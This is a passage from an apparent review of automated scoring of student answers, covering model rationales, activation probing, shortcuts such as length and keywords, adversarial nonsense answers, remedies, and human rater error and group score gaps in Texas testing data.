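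Teaching transcripts are much longer than student answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the method would. If a grader gives an answer to the doghouse question 2 points and the stated reason is a sentence about the experiment, a researcher could delete that sentence and see whether the score drops to 1.

### Comparing human and model rationales

If a model and a human grader give similar reasons for a score, they might have applied the same criteria. For *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven prompted models score 30 emails that American college students had written in Chinese, and explain each score. They turned the explanations into embeddings and measured how similar each model's explanations were to a human grader's. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction,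 and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Model | QWK with the human grader | Similarity when scores matched | Similarity when scores differed by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.865 | 0.452 | 0.457 |
| GPT-4 | 0.827 | 0.433 | 0.479 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.804 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.716 | 0.451 | 0.581 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.610 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.632 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
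| Gemini 1.5 | 0.436 | 0.446 | 0.421 |

Hua and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that models whose scores match human scores also give reasons more similar to the human graders'. For six of the seven models, the explanations were more similar to the human ones when the scores differed by one point than when they matched, although the figure for Gemini 2.0 comes from a single essay. Similarity tended to be lower when the scores differed by two points, but only two to four essays per model had a difference that large.

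The comparison between models doesn't support the conclusion either. GPT-4o's scores agreed most closely with the human grader's, but its reasons were among the least similar to the human ones. The reasons o1 gave were the most similar, and its agreement with the human scores (QWK) was more than 0.2 lower than GPT-4o's.

The similarity measure may be too crude to detect agreement about reasons. Before computing it, the researchers removed all non-English characters, which would have deleted any Chinese words that an explanation quoted from the student's email. They also removed common function words using a standard list that includes "not", so "the tone is appropriate" and "the tone is not appropriate" become the same text. The study had written reasons from only one of its two human graders, so it could not measure how similar two people's reasons would have been.

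### Training models to give reasons

Some researchers have included reasons for scores in the training. In *Rationale Behind Essay Scores* (Chu, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 or a small Llama model uses the rubric to write an assessment of each trait of an essay, such as its content or organisation. A smaller model then learns to predict the human scores from both the essay and these assessments.

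The benefit depended on which smaller model was used. For T5, an older model from Google, average QWK rose only from 0.695 to 0.708, which is less than the variation between test runs. For Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained further to follow instructions, it rose from 0.626 to 0.695. The written assessments evidently help at least some models.

To check whether the reasons were faithful, the researchers trained the smaller models on the assessments without the essays. On nearly every trait, most of these models reached over 80 percent of the QWK they had reached with essays alone. The assessments therefore predict human scores, which is expected, since an assessment that calls the organisation weak already indicates a low score. But this doesn't establish that a model given both the essay and the assessment bases its score on the assessment. A researcher could test that by giving the model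 a favourable assessment of a badly organised essay and seeing which one the score matches.

The fine-tuned Llama in *When Rubrics Change* writes a justification and then a score. Another language model, not the people who scored the essays, wrote the justifications it was trained on. That model was given the human score and asked to explain why the essay deserved it. If a person gave an essay a 3 for its use of evidence but the other model attributed the 3 to a clear claim, Llama learned the other model's reason. This kind of training can teach a model to write convincing reasons for the scores people are likely to give, but not what people's reasons were, because the training data doesn't contain them.

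The same study includes a more informative test of whether a model applies a criterion. People had scored each of 500 essays on six separate rubrics for critical thinking, and the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on rubrics that weren't in its training data. A grader that had learned only one fixed idea of a good essay would struggle to apply a rubric with different criteria.

On new essays with new rubrics, Llama reached an F1 of 0.353 after fine-tuning, while GPT-5 reached 0.450 with a prompt alone. Training Llama to rate six general traits as well, such as how clearly the essay links evidence to its claim, raised its F1 to 0.403. When it also had to write a comment on each trait, its F1 fell to 0.329, below the original 0.353.

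The model also did better, with an F1 of 0.431, when its training data included the test essays' human scores on other rubrics. Some of this gain could come from a general impression of each essay, since essays that score well on one rubric often score well on others. A better test would focus on essays that are strong on one criterion and weak on another.

### Reading criteria from a model's activations

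Researchers can also look inside the model instead of relying on explanations. According to Wang and colleagues, a 2023 study by Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé looked for the implicit rubrics of trained essay graders by finding groups of activations that work together and matching them with features people can understand. It is one of the few attempts to examine graders trained to score. The method is limited, as Wang and colleagues point out, because a model can represent many features that don't affect its decisions.

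In another 2023 study, Singla and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to the scores of a BERT-based grader. Common function words and non-word tokens contributed most, which made the grader seem to ignore word order. But when Wang and colleagues swapped words within sentences, the trained encoders' scores fell by more than a point, whereas a grader that ignored word order would have given the same scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that estimating each word's contribution separately misses effects that depend on how words combine.

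Huang and colleagues looked for both overall quality and separate criteria in the activations of their 25 models. They used 75 responses to BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan, in which students answer short questions, write an email giving their opinion and write an essay. Human graders had given each response an overall score.

For each model, the researchers used regression to predict the human score from the model's activations just before it wrote its own score. They predicted the score of each response using a regression fitted to the other responses. At the best layer of each model, these predictions explained an average of 77 percent of the variation in human scores for the essays, 63 percent for the emails and 43 percent for the short answers. After a correction for choosing the best of many layers, the predictions were better than chance in all 25 models for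 the essays, but in only nine for the short answers.

The models' own scores were much less accurate. Their median correlation with the human scores was 0.41, and no model reached 0.8. The information about quality also tended to fade in the later layers, and about two-thirds of it typically remained in the last layer. These models therefore seem to contain information about essay quality that their scores don't fully use. Fine-tuning might work partly by training the models to use this information when they score, which would help explain why GPT-3.5 needed only a few hundred essays.

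### Pushing on one criterion at a time

To find out whether the scores depended on separate criteria, Huang and colleagues first had to locate each criterion in the activations. They had Llama 3.3 worsen 26 high-scoring responses on one criterion at a time. For example, "Three tours will be given" became "Three tour will be give" in the version with bad grammar and "Three tuors will be given" in the version with bad spelling. Two trained graders checked all 104 worsened versions and identified the intended criterion every time.

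The difference between a model's average activations for the original and damaged versions gives a direction for that criterion. The directions for different criteria were partly distinct in the emails and essays but not in the short answers, where grammar and spelling had practically the same direction. The damaged versions may have caused some of this overlap, because the misspelled version in this example also lost some capital letters, which could affect how a model represents its grammar.

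The researchers then added these directions to a model's activations while it scored a damaged response. They reasoned that if the model had a separate control for grammar, the grammar direction should do more than the vocabulary direction to restore the score of a response with damaged grammar. They measured the change in the model's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each.

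For five of the six criteria, pushing in the criterion's direction raised the score by an average of between 0.17 and 0.36 points, while the direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect. But pushing in the matching direction raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than pushing in another criterion's direction, an advantage of about 2 percent. For the four criteria that the researchers could measure reliably, the matching direction had no detectable advantage in any of the ten possible comparisons with another direction.

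Poor measurement could hide a larger difference, so Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the quarter of directions they had measured most reliably. The advantage rose to 8 percent, which is still small. The advantage was also about 2 percent in the seven models that agreed best with human graders, so poor scoring doesn't explain its small size either.

From this, Huang and colleagues infer that the models have one shared control with several handles, not a separate control for each criterion. There is another possible explanation. Suppose a model judges grammar, $g$, and vocabulary, $v$, completely separately and then adds them:

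$$s = g + v.$$

If a response has damaged grammar, raising $g$ by 0.3 increases the score by 0.3, but so does raising $v$ by 0.3, even though the model distinguishes the two criteria. Raising $g$ would clearly help more only if a weak result on one criterion limited the whole score, as it does under the fixed rules in Idowu and Almasoud's four-prompt grader.

Another of the researchers' checks has a similar problem. When they removed the component that all the directions share, the pushes no longer raised the score. But if that component is roughly the average of the directions, pushing along what remains of the grammar direction increases grammar and decreases vocabulary. In a model that adds the two, these changes cancel out, so the score would not rise.

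The experiment therefore shows that the overall score doesn't depend specifically on repairing the damaged criterion, but not that the models lack separate criteria. Asking the models to score each criterion separately would be a better test. If pushing on grammar raised the vocabulary score as much as the grammar score, that would be strong evidence that the two scores share a control.

More important for the case for training, nobody had fine-tuned these 25 models, the largest of which had about 10 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on overall scores might make a model distinguish the criteria even less, because the loss depends only on the total. Fine-tuning on a separate human score for each criterion might teach the model to distinguish them better, or to raise and lower those scores together if the human graders did.

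Running the same test on one model before and after each kind of fine-tuning would show which of these happens. The test would need responses that people had scored on every criterion, which ELLIPSE has but the BESTEP set doesn't. Wang and colleagues' edits would supply damaged versions whose effects on trained graders are already known.

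## Which shortcuts trained graders learn

Training rewards a model for using any feature that correlates with high human scores, whether or not that feature is in the rubric. This is why the trained encoders that Wang and colleagues tested could ignore the order of an essay's sentences and still agree well with human graders. Researchers have mostly looked for two such shortcuts, length and keywords, and for meaningless answers that get credit.

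### A length rule for the doghouse question

Suppose ten students answer the doghouse question and people score their answers from 0 to 2. Suppose also that better answers tend to be longer, because describing a colour's effect and supporting it with the experiment takes more words.

| Human score | Length of each answer, in words | Answers that mention a lid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 8, 11 | 0 of 3 |
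| 1 | 14, 18, 22, 31 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 28, 35, 44 | 3 of 3 |

A model could give a 0 to answers of up to 12 words, a 1 to answers of 13 to 25 words and a 2 to anything longer. It would match the human score on nine of the ten answers, with a QWK of 0.92. A model that looked for the word "lid" would pick out the answers that deserve a 2 equally well.

Another student writes, "Black: its jar got hottest, so the doghouse would be warm." This answer gives an effect and a result from the experiment, so it should get a 2. It has 11 words, so the length rule gives it a 0, and it doesn't mention a lid. Someone else writes, "I would paint the doghouse white because white is a nice clean colour and Brandi and Jerry could see it easily at night, and it would also match the lid of the jar in the experiment." This should get a 0, but it has 36 words and mentions a lid, so either rule would give it a 2.

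A real model combines many features, but it favours those that are easy to extract from the input, not just those that predict scores reliably, as Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) explain in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. Length and individual words are both easy to extract from any answer, and Higgins and colleagues found that individual words strongly predict human scores on the ASAP short answers.

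### Why new answers from the same students don't reveal the fault

Developers usually test a grader on answers they kept out of the training data, but these come from the same group of students. Suppose a shortcut gives the human score on all but a share $q$ of answers, so that exact agreement is $1 - q$. If the developer splits the answers at random, $q$ is about the same in both parts, and the test result looks as good as the training result. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of $q$ but doesn't increase it.

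In the doghouse example, $q$ is 0.1 and agreement is 90 percent. If students found out that long answers score well and started padding, $q$ might rise to 0.4. Agreement would then fall to 60 percent with no change to the model, and no one could have predicted the drop from last year's answers.

Besides measuring agreement, researchers can look for signs of shortcuts in ordinary answers by checking whether a feature such as length correlates more strongly with the machine's scores than with the human ones.

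### Length

Essay length is the oldest known shortcut in automated scoring. Gao and colleagues recount a study from 2002 in which people tried to trick an essay-scoring program. The most successful essay repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. It got the highest possible score from the program and the lowest from a human reader.

In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) tested five trained graders on essays from the original ASAP contest. They inserted text such as song lyrics and lines from Wikipedia, up to a quarter of the essay. Human readers lowered their scores by about a third on average when the inserted text was song lyrics. Across all kinds of inserted text, one trained grader raised its scores for only 9 percent of the essays, but another raised them for half.

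To separate the effect of length from that of content, the researchers also inserted text while keeping the essay at its original length. Letting the essay grow instead increased the share of essays with a higher score by 12 percent if the new text came at the start and by 7 percent if it came at the end, but made almost no difference if it came in the middle.

Gao and colleagues looked for the same problem in spoken English. They used recordings from an online practice platform, where learners answer questions, give opinions and describe diagrams, and people score the responses from 1 to 6. They trained two graders on 6,642 submissions. ModernBERT, an encoder, reads speech-recognition transcripts, and wav2vec 2.0 works directly from the audio. They also prompted a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to score the transcripts without fine-tuning it.

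The table gives rank correlations for 300 new submissions. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the submissions in the same order. The last column is the speech recogniser's average confidence in each word, which the researchers included as a feature that doesn't measure length.

| Source of the scores | Human scores | Word count | Unique words | Speaking time | Recogniser's confidence |
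|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.657 |
| ModernBERT, trained | 0.761 | 0.874 | 0.911 | – | 0.655 |
| wav2vec 2.0, trained | 0.612 | 0.780 | – | 0.705 | 0.514 |
| Qwen, prompted | 0.755 | 0.733 | 0.792 | – | 0.719 |

Gao and colleagues call a feature a shortcut when it correlates much more strongly with a grader's scores than with human scores. By this definition, both trained graders rely too much on length. Qwen's scores agreed with human scores almost as well as ModernBERT's did but followed word count much less closely, so a grader can reach this level of agreement without relying so heavily on length. Gao and colleagues think Qwen relied less on length because it was not fine-tuned and so could not learn the shortcuts specific to this task.

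However, the correlations don't show that ModernBERT gives more credit for extra words than people do. Human scores also reflect some random variation and things that aren't in a transcript, such as pronunciation. Both weaken the correlation between human scores and word count.

A rough calculation can allow for this by assuming that a developer uses a straight-line fit to put a grader's scores on the human scale. The scores then have $r$ times the spread of the human ones, where $r$ is the grader's correlation with human scores. An increase of one standard deviation in word count goes with a rise of 0.761 × 0.874 = 0.67 human standard deviations in ModernBERT's score, compared with 0.55 in Qwen's and 0.66 in people's. The results are approximate because these are rank correlations, but they suggest that ModernBERT rewards length at about the same rate as people do.

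People may give long responses high scores because the speakers have more to say, but a trained grader may give the same credit for empty repetition. Gao and colleagues didn't test for this, which would require having the grader score padded responses.

### Keywords

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested how much three trained graders depended on individual words. They estimated each word's contribution to an essay's score, then deleted words starting with the least important. A BERT-based grader kept at least 95 percent of its original QWK when a quarter of the words were deleted, and the other two did so with even more words deleted. The deletions often left ungrammatical fragments. Two experienced human raters compared samples of the altered essays with the originals and said the scores should fall.

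Singla and colleagues conclude that the graders treat an essay as a "bag of words", meaning that the scores depend on which words occur but not on how they fit together. Wang and colleagues' word-swapping test is evidence against this as a general claim about trained graders, but a grader can be sensitive to word order and still give a few words too much weight.

The 2021 study also used a computer search to find short additions that would change scores. Adding three words raised the BERT-based grader's scores for 46 to 89 percent of essays, depending on the essay question. Many of these words were rare in the training data and appeared mostly in essays with one particular score. A grader can therefore learn to give higher scores for a word that happens to occur in a few excellent essays, much like "lid" in the doghouse example.

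These graders are several years old, but a more recent test on a medical exam found a similar weakness. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied a grader called ACTA. It turns each answer into an embedding, finds the most similar answer in a set that people have scored and copies that answer's verdict if the two are similar enough. The researchers trained it on about 26,000 answers to 71 questions. On real answers it was nearly perfect, with an F1 of 0.98.

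One question describes a man with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs and asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome. For questions like this, the researchers created three kinds of answer that shouldn't get credit. Some contained only words from the case description, some summarised the case without answering the question, and some combined a correct answer with plausible wrong ones, which the exam's guidelines count as incorrect.

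The table gives the percentage of these answers that each grader accepted. The two middle columns are for versions of ACTA whose training data also included undeserving answers.

| Undeserving answer | ACTA, real answers only | ACTA, plus all three kinds | ACTA, plus the other two kinds | Prompted GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 6.1 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Summary of the case | 18.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3 |
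| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 1 |

The 43.5 percent arises because an answer that includes the right diagnosis is similar to correct answers in the training set, even if it also includes wrong ones. ACTA compares whole answers and has no separate step for checking whether the student committed to one diagnosis. The 18.9 percent is closer to a pure keyword error, because a summary can share many medical terms with a correct answer without containing a diagnosis.

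### Meaningless answers

Some trained graders have given credit to text that no person would accept. In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) generated 25,000 worthless answers to the ASAP short-answer items and gave them to two trained graders. The answers were random letters, random words or correct answers with the words shuffled. The researchers counted an answer as rejected only if it got a 0.

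The older type of grader, which used short sequences of letters and words, rejected 77 percent of the worthless answers, while a neural network rejected only 53 percent. The neural network agreed better with people on real answers, with a QWK of 0.77 compared with 0.67, so a developer who chose by QWK alone would have picked the grader that rejected fewer worthless answers.

On one chemistry item, the older grader accepted more than 90 percent of the answers made of random letters. It had learned to give credit for certain pairs of letters, including the unit "kg" and others that probably came from words in correct answers. A string of 200 random letters has about a one-in-four chance of containing any given pair, and a better than even chance of containing at least one of three given pairs.

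Letter pairs help the grader match "bambboo" to "bamboo", so that students don't lose points for spelling on a science test. When Ding and colleagues removed the letter sequences and single words, the grader rejected nearly all the worthless answers of most kinds, but it agreed less with people on real answers. Making a grader stricter about nonsense can therefore make poor spellers lose points they deserve.

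Essay graders have had the same problem. In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla and colleagues tested their five graders on essays that deserved the lowest score, written by a program that strings obscure words together around three keywords. Averaged over the eight essay questions, the graders scored these essays 34, 45, 65, 81 and 92 percent of the way up the scale. The BERT-based grader gave the highest average.

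The researchers suspected that the graders were rewarding obscure words and complex sentences. In their 2021 study, however, rare words tended to lower an essay's score and common words tended to raise it. The study used different versions of some graders, so it doesn't fully rule out the earlier explanation, but it does mean we can't assume that graders reward difficult words.

### Trained and prompted graders make different mistakes

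The medical exam provides the most direct comparison. GPT-4 accepted only one of 100 answers that combined right and wrong diagnoses, while ACTA accepted 43.5 percent before it had seen any such answers in training. GPT-4 accepted 11 of 100 answers that copied words from the case, compared with 6.1 percent for ACTA, but with so few answers the difference could be chance. However, GPT-4 graded only about 93 percent of real answers correctly, so it would be a poor replacement for ACTA on ordinary exam papers.

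GPT-4's explanations suggest that it also sometimes relied on keywords. Some summaries never named the expected diagnosis, but GPT-4 accepted them because the symptoms they mentioned fit it.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a test that replaced a real answer to a science question with the single word "solution". The prompted model marked it correct and praised the student for explaining why two solutions had the same mass, an explanation it had apparently taken from the reference answer.

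Other prompted graders mark bad answers down, but not by enough. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025) describes a contest in which most of the automatic evaluators gave lower ratings to answers that didn't address the question or had their words shuffled, but those ratings stayed well above zero. Text addressed to the grader can also sway the scores that prompted models give.

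Prompted models differ in how closely their scores follow essay length. On the original ASAP essays, Kundu and Barbosa found strong correlations between length and human scores. Correlations with length were between 0 and 0.20 for ChatGPT's scores and mostly between 0.42 and 0.66 for Llama's.

Trained graders are therefore not worse in every case, but they are more likely to over-reward a feature that went with high scores in their training data, as length did in the speaking test. Prompted graders haven't learned those patterns, but they can treat an answer as including points the student left out, because their training gave them information about what a good answer would contain.

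### Penalising length during training

Gao and colleagues tried to reduce their graders' reliance on length by changing what training rewards. Their loss is

$$L = -\rho(\hat{s}, s) + \lambda\,\rho(\hat{s}, z),$$

where $\rho$ is rank correlation, $\hat{s}$ stands for the grader's scores, $s$ for the human scores and $z$ for word count or speaking time. The first term rewards agreement with people, and the second penalises scores that follow length. Ranks change in jumps, which training can't handle, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. The method needs no access to the model's inner workings, and it can target any feature that a program can measure.

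The number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement can be lost for a given reduction in the correlation with length. At $\lambda = 0.13$, training allows a loss of up to 0.013 in agreement for every 0.1 reduction in that correlation. At about this setting, ModernBERT's correlation with word count fell from 0.874 to the human level of 0.659. For wav2vec 2.0, the correlation with speaking time reached the human level at a $\lambda$ of about 0.17.

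Gao and colleagues describe the loss in agreement as minimal for ModernBERT and moderate for wav2vec 2.0, but they plot it as a curve without giving a number. The rate at which training trades agreement for a lower correlation with word count gives a rough idea of the loss for ModernBERT. At that rate, cutting the correlation by 0.215 would justify losing at most 0.028 in agreement, which would leave agreement at about 0.73. The loss could be larger on new responses, since training balances the two aims only on the responses it uses.

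The penalty was fairly selective. ModernBERT's correlation with unique words fell along with word count, as expected, but its correlation with the recogniser's confidence hardly changed until the penalty became strong. Gao and colleagues suggest that a test provider worried about cheating could set the penalty beyond the human level and accept a steeper loss of agreement.

A length penalty may be too strong even if it only lowers the grader's correlation with word count to the human level. By the same rough calculation as before, a grader with correlations of 0.73 with human scores and 0.659 with word count would raise its score by only 0.48 human standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in word count, compared with 0.66 for people. Learners who speak at length because they have a lot to say could be scored too low. The experiment shows that the penalty weakens the link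 between length and scores on ordinary responses, but it doesn't show that padding a response no longer raises its score.

### Adding bad answers to the training data

Another remedy is to put undeserving answers in the training data with the scores they should get. After training on examples of all three kinds, ACTA accepted no more than 4.1 percent of any kind, and its F1 on real answers stayed at about 0.98. Combining ACTA with four other models trained on medical text lowered the highest acceptance rate to 3.5 percent.

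Developers can't anticipate every trick, so Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues also trained ACTA on two of the three kinds of answer and tested it on the third. This training reduced its acceptance of mixed answers from 43.5 to 6.7 percent and of summaries from 18.9 to 4.0 percent, but it didn't reduce its acceptance of answers made of words from the case. The researchers generated all of these answers with a program, so real students' attempts might be harder to catch.

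Results for essays were much weaker. In their 2020 study, Singla and colleagues trained graders on equal numbers of original and altered essays, lowering the scores of the altered ones by as much as human readers had, but this helped only marginally. The BERT-based grader that scored nonsense 92 percent of the way up the scale came from a project that had already used off-topic essays and essays with rearranged paragraphs to make scoring more robust. The protection this gave evidently didn't extend to nonsense.

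ACTA's design may explain why it benefited more. It copies the verdict of the most similar answer in its training data, so each bad example directly changes the verdict for answers like it. An essay grader instead has to learn a general rule from its bad examples, such as lowering the score for irrelevant sentences.

Ding and colleagues found that, of the changes they made to their older grader, adding shuffled answers to the training data worked best. The grader then rejected most of the worthless answers and lost less agreement on real ones than it did with any other change. Adding information about sentence structure raised the rejection rate by less than 2 percent.

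### Screening and human review

A separate program can also flag odd answers before scoring and send them to a person. Ding and colleagues tried flagging answers with too many words that weren't in a dictionary. This caught many of the answers made of random letters, but it can't catch real words in a meaningless order. It also flagged about 3.6 percent of genuine answers, presumably those with many spelling mistakes. A filter that looked for unusual words flagged more than half of the genuine answers, which would defeat the purpose of automated scoring.

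Even the better filter would mostly flag honest students' answers. If 10 of 10,000 answers were nonsense, people would have to check about 360 real answers to find them. That is acceptable if a person scores the flagged answers normally, but not if the program gives them a 0.

Singla and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a language model, on ordinary essays and then flagged essays that the model predicted unusually poorly. On the three essay questions they report, this method caught at least 98 percent of essays with shuffled text and all of the computer-generated nonsense, while wrongly flagging less than 1 percent of normal essays. It caught only about 80 percent of essays in which some words had been replaced with similar ones. A second detector checked for words that contributed unusually much to the score. It was right about 94 percent of the time on a test set in which half of the essays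 had such words added.

They then tried their detectors at a language-testing company, where three experts and 20 test-takers attempted to fool the company's grader. The detectors had an average F1 of 0.89 for most tactics, including repetition and nonsense, but only 0.48 for bad grammar and partial repetition of the question. These last two are hard to treat as cheating, because bad grammar may reflect a learner's level and many honest students begin by restating the question.

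Programmes could instead send people the answers that the grader scores with the least confidence. This may help with borderline answers, but it is poorly suited to catching shortcuts, which can make a grader give wrong scores with high confidence. On the doghouse question, the length rule would give a 2 with more confidence to the 36-word answer about a white doghouse than to a good 28-word answer. Singla and colleagues reported in 2020 that their graders' confidence stayed high when they scored altered essays.

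Having people rescore a random sample avoids this problem because the sample doesn't depend on the grader's confidence, but it finds few cases. If 100 of 10,000 answers exploited a shortcut and people rescored a random 5 percent, they would see about five of the 100. That might be enough to alert a programme to the shortcut, but the other 95 or so students would keep their scores unless someone looked for their answers.

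## Human scores as the standard: rater error, bias and the Texas rescoring

Sending doubtful answers to people helps only if people score them better than the machine does, and testing programmes generally assume that they do. *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023), a set of slides for school leaders from the Florida Department of Education, calls human scoring the "gold standard" for judging the state's essay-scoring engine. But people also make mistakes, and how a mistake affects a model trained on their scores depends on whether different people make the same one.

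### Random error and shared error

Suppose 100 students give much the same answer to a question scored from 0 to 2, and the answer deserves a 1. Each grader independently gives it a 1 with probability 0.8, a 0 with probability 0.1 and a 2 with probability 0.1. A model that can't tell the 100 answers apart does best in training by assigning the scores those same probabilities. If it then picks the most likely score, it correctly gives every answer a 1, even though about a fifth of the scores it learned from were wrong.

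Now suppose that the answer deserves a 2 but is full of spelling mistakes. Spelling doesn't count on this question, but the mistakes put graders off, and 70 percent of them give a 1. The model learns to give a 1 every time. A student with this answer has a 30 percent chance of getting the correct score from a person but no chance from the model.

| | Random error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer deserves | 1 | 2 |
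| Human scores of 0 / 1 / 2 | 10 / 80 / 10 | 0 / 70 / 30 |
| Model's score | 1 | 1 |
| Two people agree | 66% | 58% |
| Model agrees with a person | 80% | 70% |
| A person is correct | 80% | 30% |
| Model is correct | 100% | 0% |

In both cases, the model agrees with a person more often than two people agree with each other. It would also pass Habibullah and colleagues' third-grader test in both, by always being right in the first case and always being wrong in the second.

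A little algebra shows why. Write a person's score as

$$h = t + b + e,$$

where $t$ is the score the answer deserves, $b$ is the error people share on answers of that kind, and $e$ is the individual grader's random error, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Given enough similar answers, a model that minimises squared error learns to predict $t + b$. Its average squared distance from a person's score is then $\sigma^2$, while the average squared distance between two people's scores is $2\sigma^2$. The shared error $b$ appears in neither figure, so comparing the model with its graders can't reveal how large $b$ is.

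Results from Texas fit this pattern. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers the reading and writing questions in STAAR, the state's school tests. On one eighth-grade writing question worth a single point, two people gave the same score 89.7 percent of the time, and the state's scoring engine matched the human score 93.5 percent of the time. If each person is right 94.6 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, two people will agree on 89.7 percent of answers, and a grader that is always right will match one person on 94.6 percent. The engine comes close to that ceiling, but it would come just as close if it had learned to give the score that Texas graders usually give, whether or not the rubric supports it.

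A programme might clean up its training data by keeping only answers on which two graders agreed. The Texas engine's data for retraining in 2024 consisted mainly of such answers. This would raise the share of correct training scores from 80 to 97 percent in the first example, but in the second it would raise the share of wrong scores from 70 to 84 percent, because two graders who share a tendency often make the same mistake. This filtering also removes many borderline answers, which are the most useful for training.

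Whether an error is random depends partly on how answers are assigned to graders. A model learns to score harshly if one harsh grader scores all the training answers, but if that grader scores only a random tenth of them, the harshness is scattered among everyone else's scores. In the computer-vision exam that Habibullah and colleagues studied, ten fixed pairs of graders each marked about 57 students, and the average gap within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 marks out of 35. The pair with the smallest gap may have been the most accurate, or its members may have had the same habits.

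Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, uses a statistical model that estimates each rater's harshness together with each student's ability. Xiao reports that systematic bias among raters, rather than random inconsistency in the machine, causes most of the error in systems that combine human and machine scoring. Collecting more scores from the same raters wouldn't remove the error caused by their bias.

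### The halo effect

The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920, is one shared error that is especially hard to see in agreement statistics. Raters form a good overall impression of a fluent essay and give its evidence more credit than it deserves, and they give the evidence in a clumsy essay too little.

An essay might deserve a 5 for organisation and a 1 for grammar. If the grader's overall impression is a 3 and each score shifts halfway towards it, the grader records a 4 and a 2. The total is still 6, so a study of total scores would miss the error. Two graders who both do this will agree perfectly on both criteria. A model trained on their scores will learn to give a 4 and a 2, and the student will get feedback that understates both the strength and the weakness.

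Averaging graders' scores removes some of the difference between their overall impressions, but not the halo effect, in which an overall impression pulls every score towards it. Researchers often look for this effect by checking whether scores on separate criteria correlate too strongly, which can mislead because the rubric itself may link the criteria. Under the Texas essay rubric, an essay that gets a 0 for ideas also gets a 0 for conventions such as grammar and punctuation. Human graders gave between 21 and 47 percent of essays a 0 for ideas, depending on the grade level. A model that follows this rule looks as though it has learned a halo effect when it gives a grammatically perfect essay with no developed ideas a 0 for conventions.

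A cleaner test would have one group of people score only ideas and another group score only conventions. If the two sets of scores were less closely related than when one person gave both, the difference would measure the halo effect. The same design would produce better training data, and it could help explain the overlap between criteria that Huang and colleagues found inside language models.

Narrow questions probably leave less room for a rater's overall impression to affect the score. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues report that two experts independently scored 130 students' answers to the biology items about smoking and anaemia, with kappas between 0.89 and 0.98 on the ten yes/no criteria. Agreement that high leaves little random error for training to average out, but both experts could still misunderstand a criterion in the same way.

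### Score gaps between groups

Shared error does most harm when it falls mainly on one group. Suppose two groups of students give equally good science answers, but one group is still learning English, and human raters take an average of 0.3 points off that group's answers for grammar that the rubric tells them to ignore. An engine trained on the raters' scores takes off 0.3 points too. A developer who compares the engine's average score with the raters' average for each group will find no difference in either group.

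Texas provides a very large comparison of this kind, subject to that limit. It covers 917,312 answers that the state picked at random for human scoring in spring 2024. The table shows the engine's average score minus the human average, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the engine gave higher scores on average.

| Students | Writing, 1 point | Reading, 2 points | Essay conventions | Essay ideas |
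|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | +0.01 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Boys | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Black | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Latino | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| White | +0.01 | +0.04 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Economically disadvantaged | +0.01 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Still learning English | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.04 |

On average, the engine produced nearly the same score gaps between groups as human scoring would have. It shifted the gap between girls and boys on reading questions by 0.03 standard deviations (about 0.02 points) in girls' favour, and the gap between white students and English learners on essay conventions by 0.04 in the learners' favour.

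Results for single questions varied more, and in both directions. On conventions in the third-grade essay, the engine scored white students 0.15 standard deviations lower than people did, Black students 0.09 lower and Latino students 0.08 lower. On a third-grade reading question, it scored every group higher than people did, by 0.15 for white students and 0.11 for Black students. Averaging over questions cancels out much of this, but a third-grader takes only one version of the test.

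The comparison also leaves out answers that fixed rules had scored. If an essay has fewer than nine words, or copies at least 80 percent of its text from the passage or instructions, it gets a 0 and no person reads it. Essays written mainly in Spanish also get an automatic 0, though these are rare and students can take a Spanish version of the test, which people score. The rules gave a 0 to about 10 percent of all essays and almost 16 percent of those by third-graders. Many of these zeros are surely deserved, but if the rules wrongly catch one group more often than another, the table can't show it.

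To find out whether an engine treats equally good answers equally, researchers need evidence of quality that doesn't come from the same graders. One option is to take correct science answers, add the grammatical errors that English learners typically make, and check whether the scores change. Walsh and Ivan ran a similar test with random spelling mistakes. If the engine gives the edited answers lower scores when the rubric says grammar doesn't count, it is wrong even if human graders would have done the same.

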